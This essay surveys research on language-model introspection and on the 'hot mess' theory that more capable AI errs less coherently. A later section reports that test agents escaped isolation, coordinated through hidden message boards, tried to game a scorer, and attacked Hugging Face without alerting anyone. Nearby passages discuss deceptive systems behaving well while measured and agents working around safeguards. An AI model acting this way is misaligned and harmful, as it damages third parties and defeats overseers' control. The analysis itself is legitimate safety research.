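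Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares the word that appeared with a stored prediction of what the model was going to say. The stored prediction would correspond to the efference copy, and the text to sensory feedback. The woman's forward model predicts the result of whatever command she has issued, so it cannot catch her putting the lid on the coffee cup. Comparing the intended word with the word on the page could catch that kind of slip.

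Another possible explanation is that inserting "bread" at the sentence made the sentence seem related to bread, so the forced reply looked like a reasonable response to it. The model would then be judging whether the word fitted, without consulting any record of an intention. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure he had not overwritten it, but a sentence can remain readable and still gain a new association. He also acknowledges that his patterns may carry unintended meanings and that the mechanism could be shallow.

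The invented short story has a human parallel. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. An explanation can sound just as sincere when the intention it describes never existed.

### Noticing an inserted concept

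In another experiment in the same paper, Lindsey told the models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. He counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning its subject, and then named the subject correctly. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted thought. This experiment measures something different from the question about "bread", so the 20% doesn't apply to that question. The two tasks worked best at different layers, so they probably depend on different mechanisms.

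Attempts to repeat the result on other models have had mixed outcomes. An independent researcher ran the task on Llama 3.1 405B, which is much larger than most models with public weights, and it failed all 400 trials. When the concept was inserted at low strength, the model wrote normally and did not mention it. At high strength, the model named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tried only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model, and either choice could have affected the outcome. The test also concerned inserted thoughts, so it does not show that Llama would fail the question about its intended words.

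Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words. Such detection is useful in a limited way, but many of these cases would count as failures by Lindsey's standard, which requires the model to identify the right concept.

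Small models' apparent ability to detect inserted concepts may be partly an illusion. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that inserting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to say "yes" to any question, which accounted for all of its apparent success. Lindsey had checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and inserting concepts did not make it say "yes" more often. But the choice of control question matters. *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open models, attributes the shift towards "yes" to how confident a model initially was in its answer. A model that is certain it cannot breathe underwater may keep saying "no" after an insertion that would change a less certain answer.

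A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain all the results, because the same small model also had some information about where a concept was inserted and how strongly. When Hahami and colleagues inserted a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two insertions 83% of the time.

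In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show that a model's reports of an inserted concept depend heavily on how it is asked. They inserted a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether the model detected one. When they asked plainly, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an insertion and 0.2% without. When they added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. A similar document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so no single prompt brings out the ability in every model.

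Part of the 39.9% may be a general effect on uncertain answers, because answers to control questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. But the model could pick the inserted concept from a list of nine far more often than chance. Its accuracy ranged from nearly perfect for "programming" to zero for "cats" and "bread".

Some models may detect more than they report. In Qwen, the internal signal for "yes" was strong a few layers before the end and then faded. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, switching off the activations that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by about 50%. Training a model to refuse requests may therefore make it less likely to report that something is wrong.

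### Comparing an answer with the plan for it

To catch its own slips, an agent would have to compare an action with the intention behind it, as well as notice disturbances. G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could do this. They gave it open-ended prompts, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The model usually settled on a topic before it wrote its first word. In some trials, they forced the answer to begin with a different topic, such as haggis. They then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

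As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token that it uses when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the question with those from a question that specifically asked about haggis. The forced opening now matched the stored numbers, and the probability that the model reported it fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subjects to below 0.01 in four and 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own food and they switched the stored numbers to those for haggis, it wrongly reported that someone else had begun its answer. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, although in some it depended on when they made the switch.

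They interpret this as a comparison between a stored intention and the answer. But the replacement numbers came from a question that named haggis, so they may have changed how the model interpreted the question. An answer about pizza would seem wrong if the question were about haggis. This explanation fits less well with the model's success before any replacement, because haggis is a good answer to a request for an interesting food. To reject it, the model needed some sign that it would not have said haggis.

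In ordinary use, models can draw on other clues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's consistent preferences. When asked, the model identified 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. Changes in writing style had the greatest effect on whether models flagged the text. Similarly, a person can recognise a forged letter by its style without remembering what she had meant to write. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question about replies whose openings they had been forced to use. On average, the models said they had intended about a quarter of those replies.

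G. and Lindsey also found a less visible form of recognition. Llama was much more certain about its next token when it was continuing its own text than when it was continuing another model's. This was partly due to an internal signal that tracked how surprising each new token was. When they artificially raised this signal, the model became less certain. Yet the signal played no part in the model's reports about forced openings. Fourneret and Jeannerod's volunteers showed a similar split, since their hands corrected for a distortion that they did not report. The surprise signal, however, is only known to make the model less certain, not to correct errors.

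Llama also made the comparison behind its reports only when it had to give a verdict. Replacing the stored numbers after it had finished its answer still reversed what it reported. The woman's brain compares prediction and feedback throughout the reach, early enough to bring her hand back towards the cup. A household robot with Llama's kind of check could carry the jar to its owner and recognise the mistake only when she asked whether it had meant to bring it.

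## Whether more capable systems follow their goals more reliably

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, thinks that more intelligent systems tend to behave less like something pursuing a single goal. He doubts the seemingly natural expectation that more capable robots will make fewer mistakes, such as realising they have brought the jar only when their owner asks, until their actions almost always follow their goals. If he is right, a very capable system with a wrong goal may be less dangerous than many people fear, because it won't pursue that goal consistently.

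### Two expectations about capable systems

One argument that more capable agents will follow their goals more reliably is that an agent that strays from its goal achieves less. Companies train and select agents for what they achieve, so over time they should get agents that stray less. Commenters on the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* make versions of this argument. One writes that AI companies want systems that can solve new problems through long chains of steps, which requires the steps to fit together. Another says that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have to be good at pursuing long, complicated goals to get anything useful done. Both commenters treat following a goal reliably as a large part of being capable, and they apply the argument to systems that nobody has built yet.

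Sohl-Dickstein describes how this expectation leads to fears of catastrophe. If a superintelligent machine is extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal it has learned, even a slightly wrong goal could lead it to overthrow governments to make more paperclips. He objects that such a machine would also need to be *supercoherent*, meaning far more consistent than any person or institution. People are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He adds that when language models misbehave, they usually do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt or on chance, and hardly ever seem to be pursuing a clear rival goal. His alternative, the *hot mess theory*, is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

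He tested it with a survey of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

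Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and one weakness is that the raters may have understood the question about coherence differently. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The question asked both how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both, but a person who enjoys chess, gardening and her job does badly on the first without necessarily undermining herself. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that observers may find clever behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. If so, a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if the two are equally coherent.

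Even if the survey is right, a less coherent system could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein describes an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A hypothetical agent with a capability of 100 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 80, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 30% has 300. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that the danger depends on how much influence a system has over its surroundings. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* restates the original argument with a premise it needs, that an agent can harm only those who are less coherent than itself. But people have driven many species to extinction, including some that the survey's raters would presumably have ranked as more coherent than people.

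### Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. The *variance* is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

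error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 or 10, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same mistake every time and the second makes different ones. Many of the models that Mishra's team trained to choose option A would score close to 0, because they gave the same letter for every question.

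Most of the tasks don't have numerical answers, so the team adapted the formula. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If there are three tests and the code fails only the third on every attempt, error incoherence is 0. If it fails one test per attempt, and fails each of the three equally often, error incoherence is 2/3.

For multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for each option, and its error was −log of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next. Its average error is 1.20. The two attempts average to 0.5 for each option (using a geometric average), and the error of that average answer, 0.69, counts as bias. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is about 0.42.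 A model that answers 0.5 every time scores 0, because the measure counts steady uncertainty as consistent error.

### The effect of longer reasoning

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (in which agents fix faults in real software), and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. When Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked one of the questions about disconnection, it gave a different response nearly every time.

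Across all the models and tasks tested, models' errors were more incoherent, and therefore less predictable, on questions they reasoned about for longer. In SWE-bench, error incoherence rose with the number of actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. A commenter on the forum post considers the result almost inevitable, arguing that all agents make more random mistakes on complex tasks and that there is no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a wrong goal to increase too. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, so they compared attempts at the same question, split at that question's median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more incoherent in the group with longer reasoning.

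This comparison is better, but it still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make any of them look right. The questions would then make the answers from longer attempts more varied, whichever model was answering. An attempt could also become long because it has already gone wrong. If the robot takes a wrong turn, getting lost makes it both drive further and more likely to end up in a random room.

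Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved their results and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

Averaging several attempts helped more predictably. For o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, averaging four attempts reduces variance to 1 and error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This works for exam answers, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as a household robot dropping a cup it is carrying downstairs.

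### The mixed effect of scale

A larger model can make far fewer errors while a greater share of its remaining error comes from inconsistency. Suppose bias² falls from 3 to 0.03 and variance from 1 to 0.1. Total error falls from 4 to 0.13, but error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Sohl-Dickstein's theory, as this measure tests it, is about error incoherence, while people who expect capable agents to be reliable are usually thinking of total error.

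Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the team describes the rise as noisy.

They found a clearer rise in an artificial task. They trained small networks to imitate a program that walks to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface:

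f(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point, and *A* determines how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. At each step, the network took the current position as input and output the next move as a string of digits. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

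*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* rejects that conclusion. It argues that the small networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, and that nothing suggests they were aiming for a different place. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. The post also argues that the paper emphasizes a few results too much. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models' errors were less incoherent in four of the five groups of MMLU questions, and only the hardest group showed a slight trend in the other direction.

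Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since the survey and the artificial task both show incoherence rising with intelligence. But the survey recorded opinions, and the artificial task used networks trained only to go downhill. The direct evidence from language models is mixed, and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent in their revised blog post about the paper.

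### What the measure leaves out

Error incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which describes an agent that is muddled or works against itself. In the critical forum post's example, a system has a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. It hardly ever makes a serious mistake, but it is about as incoherent as the measure allows because almost all of its error comes from variance. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A member of the paper's team accepted in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

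Varied behaviour can also be the best way to pursue a goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If a researcher treated "rock" as the correct answer, the player's strategy would count as mostly variance under the measure.

Sohl-Dickstein defends the comparison between bias and variance. He argues that if the system in the critic's example did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and over time, which would be much better than one consistent wrong goal. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do.

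His first argument would not help with a system that hides its goal. The critic suggests that such a system could look erratic but friendly while people were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive system counts as biased, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct if the measurements include times when the system acts on its hidden goal, but its bias will look small if they include only tests in which it behaves well.

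Neither number measures whether actions follow intentions. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer may decide to guess. Its answers will vary, even though each is the guess it meant to make. Another model may calculate 24 but write 48 every time because it has memorised the wrong answer. This error counts entirely as bias, even though the written answer doesn't match the calculation.

### Time horizons and repeated attempts

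The research organisation METR reports its results as *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, which is shorter and matters more to users who need dependable work. If both horizons grow, models are getting better at finishing long tasks, which supports the view that more capable systems are more reliable in absolute terms.

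The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons may reflect missing knowledge as well as how often the model slips. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, as the compounding-error formula assumes, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. The ratio could differ from this because some tasks of the same length require knowledge that the model doesn't have.

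Suppose two agents each succeed at half of a set of one-hour tasks. The first knows how to do all of them but slips in half of its attempts, while the second never slips but doesn't know how to do half of the tasks. They could have identical horizons. Repeating each task would distinguish them, because the first would succeed about half the time on every task, while the second would always succeed on some and always fail on the others. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, error incoherence is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Even with repeated attempts, though, an agent that lacks the necessary knowledge might guess differently each time and look like the one that slips.

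*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that when agents repeated a task, their success was only modestly consistent from one run to the next. Even the latest models it covers were not reliably more consistent on both of its benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Models that reason were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy, or average success rate.

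### Agents that pursued an unauthorised aim for days

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test developers estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what some of the agents did instead.

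OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, mostly to find a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them on impossible tasks. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

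The agents divided up the work, assigned each other jobs and handed over their notes when they were about to run out of time. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, including one that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

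The agents' actions generally fit their written reasoning, so they competently carried out their plans but pursued an aim that the designers did not want. The origin of that aim is less clear, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Training may have taught the agents to value a passing score above doing the task as intended, which would make this a case of reward hacking. But OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, and these agents may have treated requests from others as instructions.

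Hägele and colleagues had left room for such a case. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + error in the training objective

As models improve, they should pursue the objective they were given more accurately and with less variance, but this will not reduce the error that comes from a flawed objective. The researchers believed the objectives in their tasks were sound, so their experiments could not show how large that error becomes. They recommend more research on reward hacking for this reason.

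The agents also made many mistakes. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into the programs. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject strings obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so they could have had full marks almost at once. Some agents crashed their own machines during experiments. Others used coincidences to predict when the system would next reset, and were wrong. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had not found the general method they wanted, although many had been cut off abruptly the day before.

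It would be hard to calculate the error incoherence of these agents. Of the 533 established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, which suggests a very consistent failure. But the investigators studied only agents that had used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Whether an agent found the board may have depended partly on chance, and what it did afterwards depended on what it read there, whereas Hägele's method compares attempts that can't influence each other. There is also less reason for Sohl-Dickstein's hope that different copies of a model will go wrong in different directions if the copies can talk to each other.

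The report's details are also less certain than its outline. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long records, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in that analysis and expect they missed others. The attack was not entirely isolated, since they mention that OpenAI's agents had been making unauthorised message boards since May and that other companies' agents had reportedly done the same. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

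### How much harm each kind of failure can do

Consistent errors add up faster than random ones. If the household robot drifts 1 millimetre to the left at every step, it will be 10 metres off course after 10,000 steps. If each drift is randomly to the left or right, the errors mostly cancel and the robot will typically be about 10 centimetres off, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. Similarly, an agent that keeps working towards the same wrong outcome can build on its earlier steps, which an agent that goes wrong in a new direction each time will often undo.

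This reasoning applies only to errors that can cancel out. If an agent drops a cup, dropping another won't repair the first. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues compares erratic failures to industrial accidents, and describes an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry until the reactor melts down. A single lapse can cause a disaster if the agent controls something dangerous.

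Sohl-Dickstein thinks erratic systems are less likely to surprise people, because their faults will be obvious throughout development. A system that consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might cooperate until its goal conflicts with its owner's interests. Frequent faults do show up early, but rare ones may not. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over a million tasks in use, the agent would make about 100 such mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task instead of only the result. With enough trials, testers can estimate how often random mistakes will happen, but not which attempts will go wrong. They can predict every failure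 from a consistent mistake once they find the situation that triggers it.

Safeguards also work differently against random slips than against an agent that is looking for a way past them. Suppose two checks each miss 1 dangerous command in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns against multiplying the probabilities without evidence of independence, and there is good reason to doubt independence when an agent is looking for a way through. A random slip doesn't become more likely to pass the second check because the first one stopped it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for workarounds when its systems rejected their connections.

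A system can also be both mistaken and persistent. Because the agents had a false belief about the scorer, they spent days breaking into other people's computers to solve a problem that didn't exist. Most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known that nothing would check how they obtained the strings, and their mistake would have done little harm if they had given up easily.
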